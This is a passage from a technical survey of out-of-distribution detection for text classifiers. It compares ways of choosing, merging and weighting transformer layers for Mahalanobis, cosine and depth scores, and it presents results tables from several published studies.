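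Every set must include the last layer and may have up to five layers. With 12 layers that makes 562 sets, and the search took about 50 seconds. The gains over the last layer alone, averaged over several OOD datasets, depended heavily on the encoder:

| Familiar images | CLIP encoder | FPR95, last layer | FPR95, chosen layers | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, chosen layers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
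| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 45.6% | 29.0% | 0.899 | 0.934 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 42.3% | 30.7% | 0.908 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/14 | 37.2% | 37.1% | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Pascal-VOC | ViT-B/32 | 44.8% | 43.8% | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| Pascal-VOC | ViT-B/16 | 40.2% | 27.0% | 0.927 | 0.935 |

Here, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted as familiar. It rose in some cases, which the averages don't show. With ImageNet and ViT-B/16, FPR95 fell from 57 to 26 percent on textures but rose from 37 to 46 percent on scenes from the SUN dataset.

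It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the entropy criterion. *Mysteries of the Deep* reports that random sets of layers performed similarly on average, though with high variance. Much of the gain may therefore come from averaging several layers, and the entropy criterion may mainly help to avoid bad sets.

Low entropy does not guarantee good detection. If a layer gave every image the same score, its entropy would be zero and its AUROC 0.5. With fixed bins, dividing all the scores by ten would usually lower the entropy without changing the AUROC.

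### Averaging over several histograms

The entropy also depends on the number of bins. Suppose one set of layers gives half the familiar images a score very close to 0.1 and the other half a score very close to 0.9. A second set spreads its scores evenly between 0.25 and 0.5. With four bins from 0 to 1, the second set's scores all fall into one bin, so its entropy is 0, lower than the first set's 0.69. With 64 bins, its scores fill 16 bins and its entropy rises to 2.77, while the first set's stays at 0.69.

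Rai and colleagues found that this matters when familiar images are scarce. On brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 familiar images, changing the number of bins moved the AUROC by up to 19.3 percentage points. Their remedy is to compute the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and minimize the average:

$$\bar H(C)=\frac15\sum_{B\in\{4,8,16,32,64\}}H_B(C)$$

In the example, the averages are 0.69 and 1.39, so the rule picks the set with two tight groups.

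Rai and colleagues tested two medical encoders on tissue slides and brain scans, each with mildly and strongly unfamiliar images. Over these eight tests, the average AUROC was 0.546 for the last layer, 0.708 for the entropy with 16 bins and 0.856 for the averaged entropy. But with one encoder on mildly unfamiliar tissue slides, the new rule scored 0.364, lower than the last layer's 0.527.

Part of the average gain comes from one test in which the last layer did far worse than chance. Its AUROC was 0.086, so it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. Reversing the ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.914.

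### Why these rules may not transfer to text

Researchers have tested the margin and entropy rules for OOD detection only on images. The entropy rule relies on confidence scores that lie between 0 and 1 at every layer, whereas Mahalanobis distances have no upper limit. If the familiar texts of a class are Gaussian, their squared distances from the class mean follow a chi-squared distribution with 768 degrees of freedom at every layer, however well the layer separates unfamiliar text. The entropy would then be about the same at every layer and could not guide the choice.

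Fine-tuning is another obstacle. A text classifier has usually been fine-tuned on the familiar texts, unlike the CLIP encoders, which were not fine-tuned on the familiar images. Fine-tuning pulls the familiar texts into tight groups at the last layer, so a cosine score might have its lowest entropy at the layer where fine-tuning harmed detection most.

Familiar data also cannot show whether higher or lower scores indicate unfamiliar text. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) applied a Mahalanobis distance to features describing how a text's vectors change through a language model. When larger distances counted as more unfamiliar, the AUROC was 0.742 for spam but 0.457 for toxic chat and 0.444 for hate speech. Using separate labelled texts to choose the direction raised the average AUROC over four tasks from 0.575 to 0.625.

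Evidence from other kinds of data is discouraging too. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tested label-free rules for choosing among 297 outlier detectors on 39 datasets. Two of the rules favor detectors that give ordinary points tightly clustered scores, much as the entropy rule does. Neither did significantly better than picking a detector at random. Rules that favored detectors whose results agreed with the others' beat random choice, but they did not beat always using one standard detector with random settings.

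*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on text, though it concerns hallucinations. Wang, Cao and colleagues found that none of the existing criteria they tried worked consistently, so they proposed one based on intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the vectors vary locally. They estimate it from the ratio of each vector's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbors. In $d$ dimensions, this ratio exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-d}$, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The rule picks the first layer where the dimension peaks, ignoring a peak if the dimension soon starts rising steadily to a higher value.

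On five question-answering datasets, the chosen layers had an average AUROC of 0.725 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.853 with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Picking the layer with the highest dimension gave 0.684 and 0.807. Choosing the layer requires no labels, but the detector is a small network trained on labelled answers. Checking each peak also requires the next seven layers, which suits a model with 32 layers better than an encoder with 12.

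### A random set of layers as a check

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, give a reason to be cautious about any rule for selecting layers. They trained classifiers to find the token where a hallucination begins, using vectors from "critical" layers of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They had chosen these layers by using labelled data to find where the mean vectors of true and hallucinated tokens differed most in direction. The chosen layers were the outputs of five attention blocks and five feed-forward blocks.

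After a first round of peer review, they repeated the experiment with one random set of the same size. The random set had higher precision (the share of flagged tokens that were correct) and higher recall (the share of true starts found) with all four classifiers they tried. For the simplest classifier, the results were:

| Measure | Critical layers | Random layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.36 |
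| Recall | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.330 | 0.380 |
| AUROC | 0.900 | 0.854 |

The critical layers still did better on AUROC, the main measure in OOD research. The task also differs from OOD detection, and a single random draw on one model may have been lucky. Still, without that draw, the good results with the critical layers would have looked like evidence for the selection rule. A convincing test on OOD text would compare a rule with many random choices of the same number of layers, with the last layer, and with all layers.

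## Merging several layers into one vector

No known rule reliably picks the right layer before the unfamiliar texts arrive. Embedding merging avoids the choice by combining several layers into one vector.

### Averages, power means and concatenation

Let $P_\ell$ be a text's pooled vector at layer $\ell$, either the CLS vector or the mean of the token vectors. The simplest merge averages these vectors over a set $M$ of layers:

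$$P=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}P_\ell$$

A power mean generalizes the average. For each coordinate, it raises the values from the $L$ layers to the power $p$, averages them, and takes the $p$-th root:

$$P^{(p)}=\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}P_\ell^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) describes the merge in its detector, TRUSTED, as a power mean with exponent $p$, but sets $p=1$, which makes it the plain average. For positive numbers, a larger $p$ gives more influence to the largest values. Hidden vectors also contain negative numbers, and $p=2$, for example, would discard their signs.

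Concatenation joins the vectors end to end, so 12 layers of 768 numbers become one vector of 9,216.

The average has 768 numbers, like a single layer, so its covariance matrix needs the same memory and the same amount of training data. The concatenated vector's covariance matrix has about 42.5 million distinct entries instead of 295,296, and inverting it takes roughly 1,700 times as many operations. It may also have no inverse, because if $C$ classes share one covariance, $N$ training texts give it a rank of at most $N-C$. The question dataset TREC-10 has 4,907 training questions in six classes, so the rank is at most 4,901, which is enough for the average but not for the concatenated vector.

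Concatenation keeps everything the layers contain. The concatenated vector determines the average, so with exact covariances, a text's Mahalanobis distance is never smaller with concatenation than with averaging. But the distances of familiar texts grow too. For Gaussian data, the squared distance of a familiar text has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of 39 with averaging, compared with 9,216 and 136 with concatenation. To stand out equally well with concatenation, an unfamiliar text must therefore exceed the familiar mean by about 3.5 times as much squared distance.

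### Why the average favors early layers

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the vector it receives. If $u_k$ is the pooled update from layer $k$ and $P_0$ is the pooled starting vector, then $P_\ell=P_0+u_1+\dots+u_\ell$. Update $k$ is present in every layer from $k$ to $L$, which is $L-k+1$ layers, so the average is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}P_\ell=P_0+\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{L-k+1}{L}\,u_k$$

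In an average of 12 layers, the first update has a weight of 1, the seventh 1/2 and the twelfth 1/12. In the last layer's vector, every update has a weight of 1. Averaging therefore gives less weight to the late updates. These are closest to the classifier, where fine-tuning does most to specialize the vectors for the known classes.

The formula also shows that the 12 layers are not independent measurements. Neighboring layers share most of their content, so averaging them cancels little of the ordinary variation among familiar texts. The change in weights probably has a larger effect than this cancellation.

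For BERT and RoBERTa, the formula is approximate, because these models apply layer normalization after each addition, which rescales the whole vector. If the rescaling multiplied the vector by 0.8 at every layer, the first update would have a weight of 0.07 in the last layer, and the twelfth would have a weight of 0.8. In the average over layers, the weights would be 0.31 and 0.07. Averaging still favors the early updates, but less strongly than the formula suggests. The actual scaling factors vary by layer and by text, and layers with longer vectors have more influence on the average.

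### Averaging all tokens at all layers

Chen and colleagues (2022) average the tokens within each layer and then average the layers, a method they call Avg-Avg. They tested it with the same fine-tuned RoBERTa-base models and the same Mahalanobis distance as in their comparison of CLS and mean pooling, so only the vector changes. FPR95 is again the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted:

| Vector | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | FPR95, SST-2 | FPR95, 20 Newsgroups |
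|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last layer, CLS | 0.9674 | 17.42% | 48.82% | 15.75% |
| Last layer, mean of tokens | 0.9704 | 14.82% | 41.24% | 14.07% |
| All layers, CLS | 0.9738 | 13.26% | 34.73% | 15.67% |
| All layers, mean of tokens (Avg-Avg) | 0.9925 | 3.12% | 10.67% | 1.35% |

Averaging the tokens alone lowers the average error by 2.6 percentage points, and averaging the layers alone lowers it by 4.2. Doing both lowers it by 14.3, about twice the sum of the separate gains. On 20 Newsgroups, neither step helps much without the other. A likely reason is that the CLS vector starts the same for every text and collects information gradually, while the mean of the tokens reflects a text's vocabulary from the start. The early layers are therefore more useful when the detector pools all the tokens.

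About two thirds of the total improvement over the default comes from SST-2, the film-review dataset on which the default did worst. But Avg-Avg had a lower error than the default on all four datasets, so its improvement is much broader than that of token averaging alone.

Avg-Avg, which uses only vectors that the classifier already computes, also beat a method that changes the training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tune with an extra loss that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The better of their two versions had an average error of 12.45 percent in this test.

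Compared with the last-layer CLS vector, Avg-Avg raised average AUROC by 4.7 percentage points for ALBERT-base (a compact relative of BERT), 2.4 points for RoBERTa-large and 0.95 points for BERT-base. In 20 encoder-dataset combinations, only BERT-base on TREC-10 got worse, by 0.45 points. The fine-tuned sentence-similarity encoders had errors of 13 to 17 percent with their default pooling and 2.2 to 3.3 percent with Avg-Avg. Ordinary RoBERTa-base with Avg-Avg was also in the lower range, so similarity training added little once the detector used every layer.

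Chen and colleagues also searched for the best set of layers to average, using a model fine-tuned on SST-2 and its six OOD datasets. As the number of layers increased, the best AUROC rose at first and leveled off after about four. The best set had seven layers, and its AUROC was only 0.3 percentage points higher than that of all 12. They chose the sets on the test data, which inflates the best set's AUROC, so the real advantage may be smaller. The search covers only one in-distribution dataset, but it suggests that there is little to gain from choosing which layers to average.

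### Large gains for style, small gains for new topics

The probes described earlier give some idea of what the merged vector adds. Chen and colleagues ran them on the models fine-tuned on SST-2:

| Vector | Sentence length | Words present | Top-level sentence structure | Average of ten probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last layer, CLS | 48.6% | 10.8% | 49.3% | 56.3% |
| Last layer, mean of tokens | 61.7% | 12.2% | 51.9% | 59.8% |
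| All layers, CLS | 67.7% | 5.6% | 49.5% | 59.2% |
| Avg-Avg | 91.3% | 17.4% | 74.4% | 70.3% |

As with detection, averaging over both tokens and layers improves probe results much more than either average alone. Averaging the CLS vectors over the layers even makes it harder to tell which words a text contains. Avg-Avg improves results on all ten probes, including those for meaning, with the largest gains for length and structure.

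These are properties that differ between sources more than between topics. To see whether detection follows the same pattern, Chen and colleagues tested four pairs in which one type of change dominates:

| In-distribution text | OOD text | Main change | AUROC, last-layer CLS | AUROC, Avg-Avg |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Source and style | 0.6986 | 0.9757 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Customer product reviews | Source and style | 0.7546 | 0.8226 |
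| News, five largest categories | News, other categories | New classes | 0.8341 | 0.8383 |
| CLINC150 requests | Requests outside the 150 intents | New classes | 0.9758 | 0.9788 |

Avg-Avg makes text from a new source or in a new style easier to detect but has almost no effect on detecting new classes. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning makes new sources harder to detect and new classes easier to detect.

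Much of the large gain on IMDB may come from length. IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 reviews, and length is the property easiest to detect from the merged vector. The gain was 27.7 points on IMDB but only 6.8 on the customer reviews, which average 20 tokens, almost the same as SST-2. The customer reviews may also be harder to detect for other reasons, so these two comparisons cannot isolate the effect of length. Users whose unfamiliar texts are about as long as the familiar ones can probably expect a gain closer to 6.8 points.

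### TRUSTED, a merged vector with a depth score

TRUSTED also averages all the layers, but it replaces the Mahalanobis distance with rank-weighted depth. This depth measures how central the new text's averaged vector is among the averaged vectors of the training texts in the class the classifier predicts.

Colombo and colleagues used the same four in-distribution datasets as Chen and colleagues, with BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. They saved each model at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps and repeated the training with three random seeds. The averages over 1,440 configurations were:

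| Score | Last layer | All layers concatenated | All layers averaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rank-weighted depth | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.970 (TRUSTED) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.938 | 0.904 | 0.812 |

TRUSTED beat the last-layer Mahalanobis distance, the previous standard, by 3.2 percentage points. It gained most on SST-2 (0.938 against 0.863) and IMDB (0.986 against 0.933), but did worse on TREC-10 (0.976 against 0.990).

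Longer fine-tuning generally made detection worse, as in other studies. The exception was the Mahalanobis distance with RoBERTa, which overtook TRUSTED after about 10,000 steps. A comparison at a single checkpoint could therefore have favored either method.

These results are hard to reconcile with those for Avg-Avg. Averaging the layers raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.993 in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, but lowered it from 0.938 to 0.812 in those of Colombo and colleagues. The choice of encoder doesn't explain the conflict, because the AUROC also fell in their results for RoBERTa alone, from 0.917 to 0.828.

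### The same conflict on a larger benchmark

Results on MILTOOD-C, the benchmark with 27 datasets in four languages, seem to support Colombo and colleagues. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* reports an overall AUROC of 0.92 for the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer and 0.80 on averaged layers. For the other scores, averaging raised the AUROC, from 0.92 to 0.93 for maximum cosine and from 0.66 to 0.74 for depth.

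However, the last-layer figures probably cover only the English pairs, whereas the figures for averaged layers cover all four languages. With averaged layers, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.69 in French, 0.70 in Spanish and 0.76 in German. Its overall average was 0.80, so if every pair counts equally, its English average would be about 0.86, and the gap between the last layer and averaged layers would be half as large.

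Averaging layers looks less harmful in the benchmark's breakdown by dataset. Across the 24 datasets, the simple average is 0.74 for averaged layers and 0.80 for the last layer. Both methods average 0.80 on the nine English datasets. All of the loss comes from the other three languages, where averaged layers average 0.71 and the last layer 0.80.

All three sources include SST-2, IMDB, TREC and 20 Newsgroups as in-distribution data. For these four, the average AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance are:

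| Source | Last layer | All layers averaged | Covariance |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.967 | 0.993 | Shared by all classes |
| Colombo and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.812 | One per class |
| *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation*, by dataset | 0.81 | 0.82 | One per class |

The OOD texts differ somewhat between the sources, which may explain part of the disagreement. The figures for TRUSTED also suggest that such details matter a lot. On these four in-distribution datasets, depth on averaged layers scored 0.97 in the original paper and 0.82 on MILTOOD-C.

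### Possible explanations

No experiment has isolated the cause, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

The two groups' results may differ because they pooled tokens differently. Chen and colleagues average the tokens, while Colombo and colleagues describe each layer's vector only as the text's "embedding" at that layer. If Colombo and colleagues used the CLS vector, they would have missed most of the benefit of Avg-Avg. But averaging CLS vectors over the layers still improved detection slightly for Chen and colleagues, so pooling could explain a smaller gain more easily than a large loss.

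The number of classes cannot explain the conflict between the first two rows, because both use the same datasets. On MILTOOD-C, averaging the layers hurt all nine of the French, German and Spanish datasets with two classes, lowering their average from 0.87 to 0.71, but the three English datasets with two classes improved from 0.75 to 0.78. Scores changed little with 50 or more classes, from 0.88 to 0.90 for TREC with 50 classes and from 0.77 to 0.76 for CLINC150. The language, or the multilingual encoder used for some of the models, may matter more than the number of classes.

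A third possible explanation, that the covariances rest on too few examples, fits the other results poorly. Colombo and colleagues had 15,056 training posts for the 20 classes of 20 Newsgroups, an average of 753 per class, which is fewer than the 768 dimensions. The covariance of a class that size has no inverse, so the result depends on how the program handles the missing directions. But the last layer has the same problem and still scored 0.976 on this dataset. On BERT, the concatenated vector is 12 times as long as the averaged one, so a shortage of examples should have hurt it far more, yet it scored 0.904 and the average scored 0.812. Averaging also did no harm on the 50-class version of TREC, which has only about 100 questions per class.

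Colombo and colleagues suggest that merged vectors may be too far from Gaussian for the Mahalanobis distance to work well. That is possible, but Chen and colleagues got good results with the same score on merged vectors.

Averaging might also add variance in directions where fine-tuning had left very little, and much of the Mahalanobis distance's signal comes from those directions. Suppose familiar texts have a variance of 0.01 in such a direction at the last layer and 1 at an earlier layer, and the two layers vary independently. An unfamiliar text that deviates by 0.5 at the last layer, and not at the earlier one, adds $0.25/0.01=25$ to the squared distance at the last layer. In the average of the two layers, the deviation is 0.25 and the variance is 0.2525, so the contribution falls to about 0.25. Concatenation would keep the full 25.

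This would explain why averaging did worse than concatenation with the Mahalanobis distance, and why it did not hurt depth, which makes little use of narrow directions. Longer training would strengthen the effect by tightening the classes further. Chen and colleagues trained for five passes through the data, whereas 20,000 steps on TREC-10 amount to about 130 passes. If this explanation is right, averaging should also hurt results on CLINC150, where Podolskiy and colleagues first described the nearly empty directions. But Chen and colleagues found a small gain there.

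A direct test would compare shared and separate covariances on the same set of fine-tuned models at several checkpoints. Until then, the Avg-Avg results support merging layers when tokens are averaged, the covariance is shared and fine-tuning is short, but they may not carry over to other settings. Some newer detectors don't merge layers. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which flags unfamiliar prompts sent to software built on language models, averages the tokens of the second-to-last layer and uses one covariance for its two classes, safe and unsafe.

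### Training the layers to be merged

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2022) trains the layers and the merge together, whereas a fixed average takes the layers as they are. Its method, LaCL, averages the token vectors at each of BERT-base's 12 layers and passes each average through a small network that compresses it from 768 numbers to 64. Joining the 12 compressed vectors $c^1,\dots,c^{12}$ gives a vector $z$ of 768 numbers. This keeps the layers separate, as ordinary concatenation does, but $z$ is only as long as one layer's original vector.

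The training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls texts with the same label together and pushes other texts apart. For text $i$ in a batch, it is

$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\sum_{j\in S(i)}\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

where $S(i)$ is the set of texts with the same label and $\tau=0.05$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near texts from far ones. Because $z$ contains a part from every layer, the loss trains all the layers directly. A second term discourages neighboring layers from duplicating each other. It checks how closely each of the 64 numbers agrees between two neighboring layers across the batch, and adds a penalty wherever the correlation is 0.5 or more.

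LaCL has no separate classifier. It gives a new text the label of the training text with the highest cosine similarity and uses that similarity to detect unfamiliar text. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning, where the score is the cosine similarity of last-layer token means:

| In-distribution text | OOD text | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, LaCL | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, LaCL |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
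| Half of the CLINC150 intents | The other half | 0.921 | 0.949 | 39.0% | 26.6% |
| Half of the Banking77 intents | The other half | 0.886 | 0.929 | 55.6% | 35.7% |
| CLINC150 | Requests outside its intents | 0.975 | 0.983 | 12.1% | 6.7% |
| CLINC150 | Banking77 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 13.1% | 4.9% |
| CLINC150 | Snips | 0.961 | 0.982 | 27.1% | 8.1% |

Unlike Avg-Avg, LaCL clearly improves the detection of new classes, but most of the improvement comes from its contrastive loss rather than from merging layers. When Cho and colleagues added the components one at a time on the split Banking77 data, the contrastive loss lowered FPR95 from 55.4 to 39.6 percent. Connecting all the layers then lowered it to 37.6 percent, and adding the penalty for duplication lowered it to 35.1 percent. The two steps that involve several layers thus account for about a fifth of the gain.

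The lower layers still helped a little. Leaving the lower six out of the final vector raised FPR95 from 35.1 to 37.3 percent, and leaving them out of training as well raised it to 38.7 percent.

The Mahalanobis distance again worked less well with the merged vector, giving an AUROC of 0.899 on the split Banking77 data, compared with 0.929 for cosine similarity. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the training, because LaCL lacks the softmax classifier that the usual argument for Gaussian classes assumes. Having few examples per class is therefore not the only possible reason for the distance's weaker result here.

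A developer must retrain the encoder to use LaCL, and must adjust the size of the compressed vectors by hand if the number of layers changes. LaCL is also still sensitive to single words. It accepted "What oil is best for chicken" as a request about changing a car's oil, and a question about renting skis as a request for a rental car.

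## Adding up layer scores with fixed or learned weights

Score aggregation combines distances, so deviations at different layers can't cancel as they can when embeddings are merged. The simplest way to combine the 12 layer scores of a BERT-sized encoder is to average them. This works badly when one layer's scores are much larger or more variable than those of the others.

### One noisy layer can hide the signal

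Suppose a detector reads three layers, and a new text gets these scores:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean score of familiar texts | 50 | 60 | 800 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 6 | 100 |
| Score of the new text | 80 | 60 | 800 |

The new text is six standard deviations from the familiar mean at layer 1 but typical at the other two layers. Its average score is 313.3, compared with a mean of 303.3 for familiar texts. If the layers vary independently, the average scores of familiar texts have a standard deviation of 33.4, nearly all of it from layer 3. The new text is therefore only 0.3 standard deviations above the familiar mean, and the detector accepts it.

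The remedy is to standardize each layer score $s_\ell$ with the mean $m_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of familiar texts at that layer, and to average the results:

$$\bar t=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{s_\ell-m_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},\qquad \mathrm{sd}(\bar t)=\sqrt{\frac{1+(L-1)\rho}{L}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two layers. The new text has standardized scores of 6, 0 and 0, which average 2. If the layers are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the text is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. If $\rho = 0.8$, the standard deviation is 0.93, and the text is only about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. The second figure is more realistic because neighboring transformer layers share most of their content.

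An average also dilutes a signal that appears in only one layer. If one of 12 standardized scores is six standard deviations above its mean and the others are at their means, the average is 0.5. That is 1.7 standard deviations of the average if the layers are independent, but only 0.6 if their correlation is 0.8. Summing the squares of the standardized scores gives a single large deviation more influence. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) does something close to this with gradient sizes, which differ between layers by orders of magnitude. It fits a normal distribution to the logarithm of each layer's value and multiplies the densities.

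With the Mahalanobis distance, the layers' mean scores differ less than in the example, because the training vectors' squared distances from their own class means average 768 at every layer if the covariance matrix has an inverse. The spread around 768 can still differ between layers. New familiar texts may also score far above 768 at a layer where the training vectors barely vary in some directions. Estimating $m_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ from familiar texts held out of training is therefore safer.

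### Mean, median, minimum and maximum

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* tests simple rules on MILTOOD-C without standardizing the scores. For each class it combines the scores across layers, and then it takes the lowest result over the classes. The overall AUROCs were:

| Layer score | Last layer | Mean of layers | Median of layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
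| Maximum cosine | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Rank-weighted depth | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Averaging the Mahalanobis scores was much worse than using the last layer alone. The gap remains on just the English pairs, where averaging scored 0.77, and in the breakdown of 24 datasets, where its mean score was 0.66, against 0.80 for the last layer.

The scale problem would explain why only the Mahalanobis distance suffered. Cosine similarity and depth have fixed limits, so no layer can outweigh the others by a factor of ten or a hundred. The results by language point the same way:

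| Mahalanobis scores | Mean | Maximum | Median | Minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| French | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| German | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

If one layer had far larger scores than the rest, the mean and the maximum would both depend almost entirely on that layer, and their AUROCs would be nearly equal. They are within 0.02 of each other in all four languages. A single oversized layer has little effect on the median, which did much better outside English. But the median fell well short of the last layer in English, so differences in scale may not fully explain the results. Nobody has published a test that standardizes the layer scores on this benchmark before averaging them.

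The minimum scored exactly 0.50, with no variation between pairs. This would happen if some layer gave every text the same score and that score was always the lowest. The starting CLS vector could cause this if the detector included it, because it is the same for every text. With cosine scores, the minimum worked well (0.93 in English), but the maximum did not (0.57).

In the same study, running anomaly detectors such as isolation forests on the layer scores worked far better than averaging the Mahalanobis scores.

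### Weights learned from labelled examples

A detector can also learn how much each layer should count. Lee and colleagues proposed this for images in 2018. They compute a Mahalanobis score $M_\ell$ at several depths of the network and combine them as

$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\,M_\ell(x)$$

Logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes, sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$. It can handle differences of scale by giving a small weight to a layer with large, noisy scores, and it can give a useless layer a weight near zero. In the main experiments, it was trained on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 OOD images, and the OOD images came from the same dataset as those used later for testing.

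For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with house numbers as OOD images, replacing the last-layer score with the weighted sum cut the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 45.5 to 8.6 percent. Lee and colleagues lowered it further, to 3.6 percent, by also shifting each input image slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it. That step has no direct counterpart for text, because one can't change a word by a tiny amount.

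Since users rarely have labelled OOD examples, Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector on adversarial images, which are familiar images slightly altered to mislead the classifier. Across their 18 combinations of network, familiar data and OOD data, the average error rose from 5.3 to 13.8 percent. The error hardly changed for most combinations but rose sharply for a few. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it rose from 9.1 to 43.4 percent on scenes from LSUN and from 8.1 to 58.1 percent on house numbers. The layers that help detect altered images are evidently not always the ones that help detect images from a new source, and weights tuned on stand-in texts could fail on real OOD text for the same reason.

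### Weights learned from familiar text alone

In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) removed the need for abnormal examples. Their method doesn't use class labels either, so it suits text that nobody has sorted into classes.

They start from the concatenated vector $\Phi(x)=[z_1,\dots,z_L]$, where $z_\ell$ is the text's pooled vector at layer $\ell$. The aim is to find a small ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains most of the $n$ training texts:

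$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\Sigma,\,\xi}\;R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i}\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad(\Phi(x_i)-c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\Phi(x_i)-c)\le R^2+\xi_i,\;\;\xi_i\ge0$$

Here $c$ is the center, $\Sigma$ sets the shape and $R$ sets the size. The slack $\xi_i$ lets text $i$ lie outside with a penalty, and $\nu$ controls how large the penalty is. For 12 layers, $\Sigma$ has 9,216 rows, far too many to optimize, so Xu and colleagues make three approximations.

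They first assume that $\Sigma$ is block-diagonal, which means that it ignores all relations between layers. The distance then splits into a sum of one distance per layer. Next, they replace each layer's center with the average training vector $\hat c_\ell$ and take the shape from the measured covariance $\hat\Sigma_\ell$. Finally, they allow only one adjustment per layer, a weight $w_\ell$, by setting $\Sigma_\ell=\hat\Sigma_\ell/w_\ell$. With these changes the distance becomes a weighted sum of squared Mahalanobis distances:

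$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}w_\ell\,M_\ell(x),\qquad M_\ell(x)=(z_\ell-\hat c_\ell)^\top\hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1}(z_\ell-\hat c_\ell)$$

Only 12 weights remain, besides $R$ and the slacks. A penalty keeps the weights small, and the final problem is

$$\min_{R,\,w,\,\xi}\;\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2+R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\ell w_\ell M_\ell(x_i)\le R^2+\xi_i,\;\;\xi_i\ge0$$

As written, this problem can be solved by setting $w$, $R$ and every $\xi_i$ to zero, which satisfies all the constraints and gives the lowest possible value, but also gives every text a score of zero. AP-OOD's loss includes a logarithm to avoid the same problem. Xu and colleagues identify their problem with a linear one-class support vector machine (SVM), which they use in the experiments. The standard one-class SVM avoids the zero solution because it also rewards a boundary far from the origin.

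In the standard linear version, the weights are a weighted average of the training texts' layer-score vectors. The average training score is about 768 at every layer, so unless one rescales the scores first, the weights may be fairly similar and the learned combination could be close to a plain sum. If so, its good results conflict more with the claim that plain sums never work than with the plain mean's failure on MILTOOD-C. One difference is that Xu and colleagues estimate a single covariance per layer from all the training texts, while the benchmark uses one per class.

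### Results with and without further training

Xu and colleagues tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on two kinds of unfamiliar text. In one test the familiar texts were film reviews from SST, and the OOD texts were 500 samples each from 20 Newsgroups, Multi30k, RTE and SNLI. In the other, the detector learned from the 15,000 training requests of CLINC150 without their intent labels. It then had to separate 4,500 new requests of the same kind from 1,000 that fit none of the intents. The AUROCs were:

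| Input to the one-class SVM | SST, BERT | SST, RoBERTa | CLINC150, BERT | CLINC150, RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vector of the best single layer | 0.927 | 0.898 | 0.646 | 0.599 |
| Average of all layer vectors | 0.818 | 0.910 | 0.629 | 0.571 |
| Largest value of each coordinate over layers | 0.672 | 0.932 | 0.630 | 0.549 |
| 12 Euclidean distances | 0.901 | 0.995 | 0.553 | 0.569 |
| 12 Mahalanobis distances | 0.933 | 0.998 | 0.767 | 0.786 |

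The Mahalanobis distances did best in every column, even though Xu and colleagues chose the best single layer using the test data. A word-count baseline scored only 0.780 on SST and 0.585 on CLINC150.

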